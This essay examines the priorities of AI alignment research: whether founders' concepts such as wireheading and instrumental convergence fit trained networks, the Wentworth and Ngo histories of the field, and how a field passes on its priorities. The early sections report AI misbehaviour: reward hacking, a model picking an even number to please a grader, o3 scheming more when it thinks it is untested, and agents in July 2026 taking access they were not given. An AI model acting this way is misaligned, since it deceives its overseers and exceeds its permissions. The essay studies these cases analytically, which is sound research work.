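A new finding may share only its name with an old prediction. This matters because many people regard recent misbehaviour, such as the reward hacking by OpenAI's agents in July, as proof that the early writers were right. In one well-known case, a program in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because the developers' scoring rewarded it for doing so. In the wireheading that Bostrom feared, the system instead works out for itself that it could seize the reward signal. Turner's rule is that we can't call both "reward hacking" and then use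 the boat as evidence for wireheading.

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner applies the rule to an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually led the model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate is evidence against wireheading in that model, but a more capable model might behave differently. Other cases are hard to classify. If a model tampers with the clock that times its program, it is unclear whether it has changed the reward function or only something the function measures. One reply to Turner calls the popular use of "reward hacking" incoherent.

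A better test would distinguish a system that wants a good grade from one that wants to do the job. The two behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses this by changing what a model believes about the grader. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented textbooks, news articles and academic papers that treat some claim about what the grader rewards as true. If the copies then behave differently, beliefs about the grader must have caused the difference. The researchers didn't rely on putting the claim in the prompt, because models can be suspicious of what they read there.

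OpenAI, which also published the work, gives an example of the behaviour the method is meant to measure. A user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

This looks more like the old concept than the boat does, because the model reasoned about the reward. *Demand characteristics* suggests how that could happen despite Turner's formula. Language models read about AI training before they undergo it, so they can guess what the developers are rewarding. If the guess leads to a high score, training strengthens the habit of guessing. Bostrom expected wireheading only in a system with a good enough model of the world to think of it, and a language model that can make these guesses meets something like his condition.

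Yet caring about a grader's opinion is different from taking control of the signal. A model might also please the grader for another reason, such as stopping developers from changing its other goals, and the researchers' definition doesn't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* also discusses a simpler explanation, that any capable model will consider where its input came from, so it may notice a test without wanting approval.

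The same doubts apply to deception in tests. Researchers who trained OpenAI's o3 model not to scheme found that the training didn't eliminate scheming, and that the model's behaviour depended partly on whether it thought it was being tested. Readers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect this from a system hiding its aims, but we would also expect it if developers had rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look for a hidden aim that the model protects across many situations.

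The July incident is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first appears. The agents did gain access and equipment that nobody had given them, as a means to an end. But the concept predicts that agents with different goals will do this, and these agents had much the same goal. A fairer test would give copies of one model unrelated jobs, such as planning a holiday and proving a theorem, and leave the same forbidden resource within reach of each. If they took it about equally often, and their training had not rewarded taking it, the prediction would have been correct.

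| Concept | What people assumed | Does it hold for trained networks? | Does it still yield findings? | Would anyone invent it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function that someone must write correctly | Programmers specify a goal, and the machine follows it to the letter | Not for the system's goals, but scoring rules have similar faults | Yes, about flawed scoring rules | Only as a warning about scoring rules |
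| Reward as the goal | A system trained on reward comes to seek it | Not automatically, though some models act on what they think a grader wants | Yes, through tests such as Apollo Research's | Probably, in terms of graders |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems pursue their goals hard, whatever the goals are | Partly, since agents exceed their permissions to finish tasks | Yes, though the theorems have taught us less than experiments could | Probably, in terms of access and permissions |

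The utility function is the clearest case of inertia, though only in its original form. A funder who accepts these answers has good reason to pay for better scoring rules and tests for reward-seeking, but little reason to pay for attempts to write down all of human values. She should be wary of theorems about randomly chosen goals unless the papers connect them to how training shapes goals.

Defenders can again reply that the old ideas were about future systems, and the field does exist to anticipate what nobody has built yet. But Pope's side is also right that people can use "future systems will be different" as an excuse never to change their minds. Barnett suggested a remedy in 2023, when he offered to consider bets against anyone who thought that AI systems would remain unable in the near future to tell good outcomes from bad as reliably as people can. Defenders of the other two concepts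 could similarly say, before anyone runs the next experiment, which results would lead them to drop the concept.

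## The rival history in which the hard questions were dropped

Turner and Pope think that alignment researchers held on to their founders' ideas for too long, while other insiders think they dropped them too soon. In both accounts, something other than the merits of the questions decided what people worked on. But a funder who believed Turner would spend less on the founders' questions, while one who believed the other insiders would spend more.

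### Looking where the light is

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published a "postmortem" of his field. He began with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thought most people in AI safety were doing the same thing by choosing problems on which they could make progress and leaving alone the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

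He explained this partly by what the field rewards. A researcher with a tractable problem soon has results, which bring her jobs, grants and status. She can then hire and train others, who learn to work on similar problems. Someone who spends three years stuck on a hard problem has nothing to show and may have to leave.

Some invented figures show how strong this effect could be. Suppose half the researchers in a field work on hard questions and half on easy ones. Each year 30 per cent of the first group leave, against 5 per cent of the second, and newcomers divide themselves in the proportions they find. After ten years the ratio of hard to easy is

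(0.70 / 0.95)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.047

so fewer than one researcher in twenty still works on a hard question, although nobody ever decided that the easy ones mattered more.

Wentworth also described how an individual researcher drops a hard question. The researcher gets stuck on it, finds this unpleasant and flinches away to a nearby problem that she can solve, then persuades herself that it bears on the original one.

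The trouble with this account is that sensible people also give up on questions that yield nothing. Peirce would have told them to, since he wanted scientists to weigh what they could learn against the effort. To tell flinching from good judgement, we need to know whether the researchers had learned something that made the hard question look hopeless. MIRI is an awkward case for Wentworth, because jobs and status don't explain its change of priorities well. Its staff and donors admired hard questions, yet in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time.

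### How safety work became product work

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, tells a more specific history in *What just happened?* (2026), a sequence of posts. He says alignment researchers planned to make alignment advance faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, and mostly achieved the opposite.

Ngo's story centers on Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI. Christiano argued that companies might build "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. If so, researchers could start with the kinds of system that already existed instead of waiting for a theory of intelligence. Ngo accepts that events have shown this prediction to be right, along with Christiano's view that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. But he objects to the research strategy that went with it.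 He thinks Christiano's framework left out the possibility that people could build AGI without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it.

Christiano and others then proposed ways for people to supervise systems whose work they couldn't check unaided, an aim called scalable oversight. In one proposal, iterated amplification, many copies of a system that imitates a careful person would work together on problems too hard for one. In another, debate, two systems would argue opposite sides before a human judge. But most of the practical work went into reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers tried this method first on simple simulated tasks and then on language models. Ngo says someone who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same.

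He follows the work through three companies. At OpenAI, some alignment researchers joined a project called WebGPT, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. A researcher from that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate while at OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model in 2020. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. In Anthropic's first paper, researchers aimed to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, which required them to build an assistant first.

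Much of this rests on Ngo's memory and on two journalists' books, though Ngo counts himself among the people at fault and admits that he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power. The published papers are better evidence. They present the work as alignment research, and it produced techniques that companies needed for their products. This shows that alignment research and product work had merged, but not why the researchers let that happen.

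It is less clear how much human feedback mattered to ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies with a result from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He takes the larger model to have already been trained on good examples, which would make this a strong reply. But he added that detail to OpenAI's sentence himself, and the InstructGPT paper's headline comparison is with ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training. That comparison can't separate the effect of human feedback from the effect of good examples.

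Researchers also had a general argument for speeding up progress, based on "overhangs". If AI systems lag behind what existing hardware or money would allow, someone could suddenly close the gap, so it may be safer to make progress now and leave less room for a jump later. Ngo observes that each person applied this argument to whatever they were working on and assumed that something else would limit progress afterwards. One relied on a shortage of hardware while speeding up algorithms, and another relied on slow algorithms while attracting investment. If enough people reason like this, nothing is left to limit progress. This doesn't refute any single overhang argument, but it is a good reason to ask anyone who makes one which limit they are relying on and who else is trying to remove it.

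If we suppose all the claims are true, we can see that Ngo is making two complaints. The first is about people. He says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power. The second is about the choice of questions. He says the field neglects agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it reasons, and he calls it the only branch of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. Someone could accept everything he says about the companies and still doubt that agent foundations is the neglected question.

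### What the replies dispute

Ngo's history of decline depends on an earlier good period, and he calls the early rationalist community "a beacon of intellectual clarity". Wei Dai, a pioneer of digital currency and an early participant in that community, disagrees. He says that MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. Dai argues that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that plan.

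Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's statement of the plan around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a former employee's recollection that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt at AGI. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Ngo also answered that the plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theory, and if that step failed, nobody would have built anything. This defends the plan's safety, but not the founders' strategic judgement, which Dai was criticising.

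Others doubted that agent foundations deserves the place Ngo gives it. One of its early researchers, who contributed to a result that Ngo admires, wrote that it has little connection to the AI systems that companies are developing and is "only" an enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. His doubt carries some weight because he has every reason to praise the subject. Another reader thought intelligence was too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. That is true, but Ngo chose subjects in which somebody succeeded, and he concedes that this kind of theory has not worked in some other fields.

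Several readers pointed out that a good theory of agents might speed up capabilities too. Expected utility theory, for example, arguably helped make reward a meaningful idea, and so helped reinforcement learning. Ngo believes that conceptual work favours alignment, but he acknowledged a deep disagreement with his critics that he still has to resolve. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that restricting which questions people may ask is hostile to scientific progress, but added that a compelling enough analysis could make them rethink their career.

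### What would have happened otherwise

The most damaging reply to Ngo's history came from a reader who suggested that alignment researchers advanced capabilities more than alignment because capabilities were much easier to advance, and that anyone who drew attention to AGI was bound to inspire some people to race towards it. If so, the history may be accurate without describing any avoidable mistake.

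*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) considers the alternatives. Before about 2016, researchers would have had to convince the people who went on to found AI companies, with little experimental evidence to show them. Later, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could have agreed to stop together at a shared threshold, but each wrote its promises in different terms. Other companies were close behind. In July 2024 Meta's freely available Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index of capabilities. By July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 had caught up with OpenAI's o3. An agreement among three careful firms might have held for only a few months before another company passed them.

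That argument is stronger for 2024 than for 2018, when few people outside OpenAI took large language models seriously. A firm can copy a rival's product quickly even if inventing it would have taken longer. How quickly others followed therefore doesn't show how long they would have taken alone.

Even if people agreed on the history of the companies, they would still have a calculation to do. Suppose that without the work on human feedback, dangerous systems would arrive in ten years, and researchers would do 1 unit of useful alignment work each year. The feedback work gives researchers better systems to study, which makes each year 20 per cent more productive, but it also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

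| Years by which the danger comes sooner | Useful alignment work done |
|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback work) | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| 1 | 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 |
| 2 | 8 × 1.2 = 9.6 |

The two effects cancel at 20 months. Nobody knows either figure that accurately, so people who want to join an exciting project can choose figures that justify it, which is Ngo's point about motives. People who dislike the companies can also choose figures that suit their view.

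Historians will also find it easier to see what people did than what they held back. In a comment on *What just happened?*, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalled that at a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed giving language models space to write out their thoughts, and software that would help them act as agents. These looked like easy ways to increase capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping people and raising money. This is one person's account of his own group, but it supports Wentworth's claim about what the field rewards, and it means Ngo's record of the period probably understates how much restraint there was.

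### Comparing the histories

| | Old ideas survived by inertia | Researchers dropped hard questions (Wentworth) | Safety work merged with product work (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What distorted the agenda | A small circle's picture of AI, and habit | Jobs, grants and status for quick results | A wish for impact and closeness to power, with flexible arguments to justify it |
| Neglected question | How training shapes goals, and how many systems interact | The problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives | What an agent is, in theory |
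| Observation that would favour it | Researchers keep a concept after fair tests go against it | Researchers leave a hard question while they are still making progress, once easier work pays better | Without the safety teams, companies would have released comparable chatbots years later |
| Change it suggests | Move effort from the founders' questions to present systems | Protect and fund slow work on hard questions | Stop promoting "alignment research" in general, and fund theory by people with integrity |

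The dispute also depends partly on how well present methods work. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, dropping the hard questions did little harm. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post, also says that the properties of language models have removed some old worries, but offers a guess that only 10 to 20 per cent of the work is done.

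Wentworth or Ngo could say that the incentives they describe have shaped these opinions. That would be the genetic fallacy if offered as a refutation. It also fits Garriga-Alonso badly, since people seldom gain by declaring their own job unnecessary. The better reply is that methods can work on present systems and fail on more capable ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been trained by those methods, but they weren't superintelligent, so the incident is better evidence that current methods are unreliable than that a theory of agents would have helped.

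### When plausible histories recommend opposite changes

Agreement about the history would not settle the priorities either. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen shares Ngo's worry that alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities, but Nielsen (2025) says the neglected problem is how vulnerable the world is to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue. On that view, a funder would support research on defending power grids or controlling pathogens, not on the theory of agents. To choose between these projects, the funder has to ask what each could achieve.

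Both histories make a question's popularity weaker evidence of its importance. If Turner is right, the long attention to instrumental convergence is poor evidence that it matters, and if Wentworth is right, hard questions aren't necessarily hopeless just because few people work on them. Both could be right, because the field may have inherited some of its questions without checking them and abandoned others for bad reasons. A funder who accepts both histories should give less weight to how many people work on a question.

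She also shouldn't split the difference and do nothing. Suppose that moving a million dollars from work on present models to agent foundations would gain 3 units of value if Ngo is right about the theory, and lose 3 if the critics of old concepts are right. If she thinks each equally likely, the move has an expected value of zero. But suppose a study would identify the right side 80 per cent of the time. If it favoured the move, the expected value of moving the money would rise to

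0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8

There is an even chance of that result. Otherwise she would leave the money where it is and gain nothing, so she should be willing to pay up to half of 1.8, or 0.9 units, for the study. Supporters of agent foundations could, for example, use their theory to predict something about trained networks that engineers wouldn't expect, and say beforehand what result would count against them. Interviews with people who left hard questions would also help, especially if their old notes and grant applications showed what they thought at the time.

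Some projects look worthwhile whichever history is right. Ngo counts the game theory of several agents as part of agent foundations, and one of the results he praises is about programs that cooperate after proving things about each other. Critics of the single-agent framing also want more research on how systems interact. Their agreement doesn't show that the research will succeed, and proofs about idealised programs may be of little help in understanding competing booking systems. But a funder who can't decide which history to believe could start with this research.

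## How a field passes its priorities on

Most people who work on AI risk today never posted on the mailing lists where Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about singletons. If those arguments still affect what newcomers study, something must have passed the old priorities on to them, such as a reading list, a supervisor, an admissions panel or the conditions of a grant. If nothing did, a critic's history of the arguments may be accurate and still explain nothing about the present agenda.

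Four checks help to tell a real carrier from a plausible one:

1. Newcomers came across it before they chose their question.
2. People who never came across it choose differently.
3. The newcomers didn't already have the priority.
4. The priority fades where the carrier disappears.

A training programme can pass on a field's priorities through whom it admits as well as what it teaches. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme, and half of them already want to study single AI systems. The programme admits 50 people, 40 of whom want this. A year later, 45 of the 50 are studying single systems. Admissions raised the share from 50 to 80 per cent, while teaching raised it only from 80 to 90. Changing the reading list would therefore have much less effect than changing who is admitted, and neither change would explain why half the applicants already had that interest.

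### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several colleagues studied how the field passes on its priorities. The paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's essay. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money from his cryptocurrency business into the field. She wanted to see what the money would do for a group that was already close-knit.

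Ahmed and her colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Like ethnographers, they describe what members do in four settings to explain how the group keeps going and spreads its ideas.

Web forums and career advice are among the settings where a field passes on its priorities. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus club, find the forums, and take a job at an AI company because of what she reads there. Existing members also decide who may join some of the discussions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a newcomer can join the AI Alignment Forum only by earning "significant trust" from its members, for instance by posting good work on the rationalist forum LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Career advice also affects which jobs people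 see as important. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, for promoting researchers over people who start organisations.

Forecasters pass on priorities by choosing what to forecast. Once someone publishes a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, people can easily discuss it and compare it with other risks, while an outcome that nobody asked about has no probability to discuss or compare. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for writing up the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Open Philanthropy said it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants, so forecasters who thought the danger small were free to say so, but they would still have been answering a question about existential risk.

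Newcomers learn from research papers which problems already have methods and readers. Many have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail how a neural network computes its answers. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls this surge "misguided" and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complain that the newcomers rediscover old methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream conferences. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, offer the more ordinary explanation that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

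The best example of a prize competition is the one run by Bankman-Fried's foundation, the Future Fund, which offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Then his company went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. A note on the announcement advised entrants to save their work and submit it to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which drew 135 entries. The priority outlasted the fund because another funder with similar interests was asking much the same question.

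Newcomers clearly do come across forums, papers and prizes, so all of this passes the first check. The second check is harder to apply because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth. AI ethics researchers also have mentors, funders and conferences, and nobody can tell from a study of one community whether its members inherit more of their priorities than other researchers do.

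The editors of the special issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that some of its papers had struggled to find a publisher, and that earlier reviewers had often objected to criticism of a research community. So they published the papers together and had the authors review each other's work. AI safety researchers had a similar reason to build their own forums. According to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

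Some Future Fund grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and Ahmed says the professors thought of the money as an ordinary grant. This is her most useful observation for critics, because it shows one way an ideology could shape the work of people who don't hold it, a question Gebru and Torres had left open. A donor can pay for a professor to spend time on one question rather than another without persuading her of anything. A critic would still need to find out what the professors would have studied otherwise.

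### Who works with whom

If researchers pass priorities to the people they work with, a map of collaborations should show where priorities can easily spread. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, drew one for AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Because the search let in many irrelevant papers, they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and keep only papers mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

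The study counted a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed. The study classified authors the same way, linked co-authors, and left out anyone with only one paper. To see what chance would produce, it shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and measured again.

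| Measure | Result | If labels made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within the same group | 83.1% | About 50% |
| Shortest paths between the groups that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The 50 per cent is what two groups of similar size would give by chance, so researchers clearly do prefer their own side. But the 83.1 per cent seems to exclude collaborations with mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of collaborations involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and that 68.2 per cent of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. Of 1,000 collaborations involving a safety researcher, 735 would then be within safety and 265 would cross to the other side. If all 265 were with ethics researchers, there would be another 568 within ethics:

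(735 + 568) / (735 + 568 + 265) ≈ 83.1%

This matches the overall figure but leaves no room for mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned each to one side. A single ethics term is enough to classify a safety author as mixed, so the 51 per cent probably overstates how many people work in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that a few authors connect the two fields. However, the best-connected 1 per cent carried almost as many of the paths after the shuffle, so most of the concentration arises because a few authors write many papers with many people. The distance between the fields is also modest. Only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, so they were slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference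 between same-group and cross-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

Co-authorship is good evidence of who works together, but Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that it can't show who reads whom. They also left out journals, preprints and company reports, and their conference data don't cover the forums and prizes that Ahmed and her colleagues studied. Their list of safety terms includes "testing" and "AI robustness", so the field's founders may have had little influence on many of the safety papers. The map also can't show whether researchers took their priorities from their co-authors or chose co-authors who already shared them. To find out, someone would have to follow newcomers from their first papers and see whether their research topics changed after they joined a group.

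### What separation can be good for

Some of the separation probably comes from differences in method. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects evidence directly from people, for example through interviews or experiments. Technical researchers tended to value such work less and to collaborate less across disciplines. This could be prejudice, or it may be that interviews are of little use for studying the inside of a neural network. The most serious obstacles to research with people were practical, such as too little time, money and access to participants. Many respondents also described tensions with their mentors and institutions, which suggests that supervisors also pass on a field's priorities. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings both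 fields together, so their respondents were probably more open to collaboration than most researchers.

Universities also pass on priorities, including which questions to ignore. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that every interviewee at a leading AI company said colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI. The academics interviewed had often given the subject little thought, and described universities as sceptical places, shaped by decades of broken promises about AI and by reviewers who reward criticism. Company staff may therefore have absorbed an interest that suits their employers, while academics may have learned to dismiss a question because earlier researchers were wrong about when AI would advance. People who already cared about self-improving AI may also have been more likely to join the companies.

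Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes what safety researchers gained by working outside universities. Academic computer science departments can't afford to train the largest models, and researchers often can't study the best systems without help from the companies that own them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. The forums provide quick and detailed discussion, whereas overworked conference reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing. So if these researchers had waited for the universities, some of their questions might not have been asked for years.

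A small group whose members often share funders, friends and offices can mistake its own agreement for evidence. Companies also filter research, which could shape an agenda even if nobody at the company had read Bostrom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that colleagues avoided projects if they expected the company to block publication, and another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

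The field has also changed, so it does not pass on its priorities perfectly. According to Bo and colleagues, AI safety has responded to critics by including research on governance and on the safety of whole systems, including the people who run them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 experts. Many still thought the main threat was a takeover by a misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more disagreement with the standard views than expected. Google DeepMind has withdrawn from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, so research fashions can end. None of this shows that funding has shifted as much as opinion.

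### Who counts as a safety researcher

A field can also pass on its priorities through how it defines itself. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider what they call the Safety Conception, a simple definition under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, research on biased software, misinformation and loss of privacy is AI safety research. They argue that many people in the field would accept the definition but don't follow it in practice, because they reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems or treat safety as a branch of engineering.

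A field's boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments consult as experts. A reviewer who turns down a project as "not really safety" never has to compare it with the projects she accepts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every attempt to reduce harm on its merits and to include experts on social harms in political discussions of AI safety.

Their definition would remove one excuse for neglecting a question, but it wouldn't rank the questions, so a foundation could adopt it and go on giving nearly all its money to the same projects. The words "aimed at" are also a problem because they make intention alone enough for work to count as safety research. Ngo's history suggests that researchers who aimed to reduce harm also helped companies build their products.

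### Whether better checking would help

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that alignment researchers have to show that a system won't fail catastrophically, which takes different evidence from showing that it usually works. He proposes a code of eight principles for how the field decides what to believe, covering independent verification, openness about methods and explicit accounts of uncertainty. The code comes with a scoring scheme that conferences, funders and companies could use.

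In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations. Navaie rated the papers himself, and a larger study with a second rater is under way. He reports no equivalent figure for other AI papers. That comparison would help in interpreting the result, because a paper that makes a new claim can seldom cite anyone who has already repeated the work.

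More independent checking would make it harder for weak results to spread through a close-knit group, but it would do less to change the group's priorities. Engineers who repeated all nine studies of leaks at the chemical plant could confirm every cause in the catalogue without learning anything about fires. Outside teams might bring new questions, but only if funders let them do more than repeat the old studies.

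The code could also pass on the field's priorities. Navaie's principles suit research that looks for a definite failure and tries to provoke it. Someone studying how people gradually lose influence over institutions may have no single failure to test for, and might score badly even if her question were more important.

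## Finding and counting research that was never done

A critic who thinks that AI risk researchers have neglected a question has to show that something is missing. She can't quote research that was never done, as she could quote a bad paper, so she has to say what the research would have been, who wanted it and how much of it there should be.

### Undone science

Sociologists call such research undone science. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use the term for research that social movements or other civic groups think could benefit many people, but that scientists and funders have ignored or left unfinished. David Hess, one of those colleagues, calls it "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality" in his own book *Undone Science* (2016, quoted in Raza, *Science as Social Struggle*). Hess means that the gaps form a pattern, because powerful groups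 have the most influence over what gets funded and the questions they have no interest in tend to stay unanswered.

By this definition, research counts as undone science only if somebody wants it. That makes undone science easier to find than theories nobody has thought of, because a critic can ask the people who want the research. It also means anyone who calls a topic undone science is taking a side. Frickel and colleagues point out that one group may badly want research that another considers dangerous or a waste of time.

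One of their cases comes from Louisiana, where people living beside refineries and chemical plants suspected that the pollution was making them ill. Regulators usually collected air in steel canisters over 24 hours, every sixth day, and compared the results with legal limits set as averages over eight hours or a year. Campaigners gave residents "buckets", cheap devices that take in air for a few minutes, so that they could test the air when it seemed worst, for instance after an accident.

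In 2001 campaigners took a sample near a refinery in New Sarpy and announced that the air contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. An official at the state's environmental agency complained that nobody could compare a few minutes' air with a limit defined as an average. He was right. But suppose that the pollution stayed at that level for 15 minutes and the air was clean for the rest of the day. A 24-hour sample would then show

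29 × 15 / 1,440 ≈ 0.3

or about 30 per cent of the limit, and on five days out of six nobody would have taken one. The official method therefore couldn't answer the residents' question, which was whether short bursts of pollution harmed them.

In the nearby town of Norco, air samples that residents collected in buckets contained very high levels of toxic chemicals. In 2002 Shell's chemical company began an extensive monitoring programme there, but it too measured long-term averages. A count of studies of Norco's air would have risen, even though the residents' question was still unanswered.

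### Four tests

A topic may have few papers because the research isn't feasible, because somebody had good reason to give it low priority, or because people are doing the work in secret or under another name. A critic should check for these explanations before calling the topic undone science.

In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and an official body that advises the United States and Canada on their shared waters argued that governments could never test every industrial chemical containing chlorine, because there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands, counting by-products. They wanted governments to presume that the whole class was dangerous and make companies justify the exceptions. Frickel and colleagues call the systematic testing "undoable", and warn that people who keep asking for more of it help to preserve the rules that depend on it. Research on how AI systems interact could run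 into the same problem. With 100 systems there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a critic can't reasonably demand tests of them all and needs to propose a smaller project, such as testing the combinations that companies sell.

Research may also be feasible only for certain people. An AI company can study how millions of customers use its chatbot because it has the records, but a university can't unless the company shares them, however much grant money the university has.

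Judging whether a topic deserves its low rank is harder. Some breast cancer campaigners want more research on environmental causes of the disease. Sahra Gibbon, another of the co-authors, interviewed supporters, staff and scientists at a leading British breast cancer charity and found that very few of the women wanted to influence which research it funded, so to most campaigners nothing was missing. The critic can't settle the matter by counting supporters on each side, but she can find out whether anyone compared the topic with the alternatives and gave a reason for passing it over. MIRI gave a reason when it moved away from technical research, and a critic can examine it. If nobody gave a reason, the low rank is only an accident.

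Companies may do research without publishing it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons. Research that makes a system safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Published work on defending systems against attack could show attackers which defences to expect. A company's researchers may also not want to spend the effort to write a paper. A critic outside a company can still ask whether it would gain from doing the research and from keeping it quiet. If it would gain from both, a low count of published papers is weak evidence that the research wasn't done.

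Secret research is different from research that people are afraid to do. Joanna Kempner, one of Frickel's co-authors, interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities about subjects they avoided. Some who studied alcoholism wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but many researchers avoided such trials because they expected campaigners for lifelong abstinence to object. In that case the research is missing, and more funding might not be enough to get it done.

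Delaney and colleagues also show how research can be hidden under another name. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into 11 categories. They put none under multi-agent safety, which covers risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Yet DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published "Melting Pot", a set of tests of how well agents cooperate. Its papers on these topics didn't qualify because their titles contained none of the search terms, their first authors worked elsewhere, or DeepMind's website didn't link to them. Delaney and colleagues say their zero understates the work, but a reader who saw only the table could easily think the companies had done none.

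### What Strauss and colleagues counted

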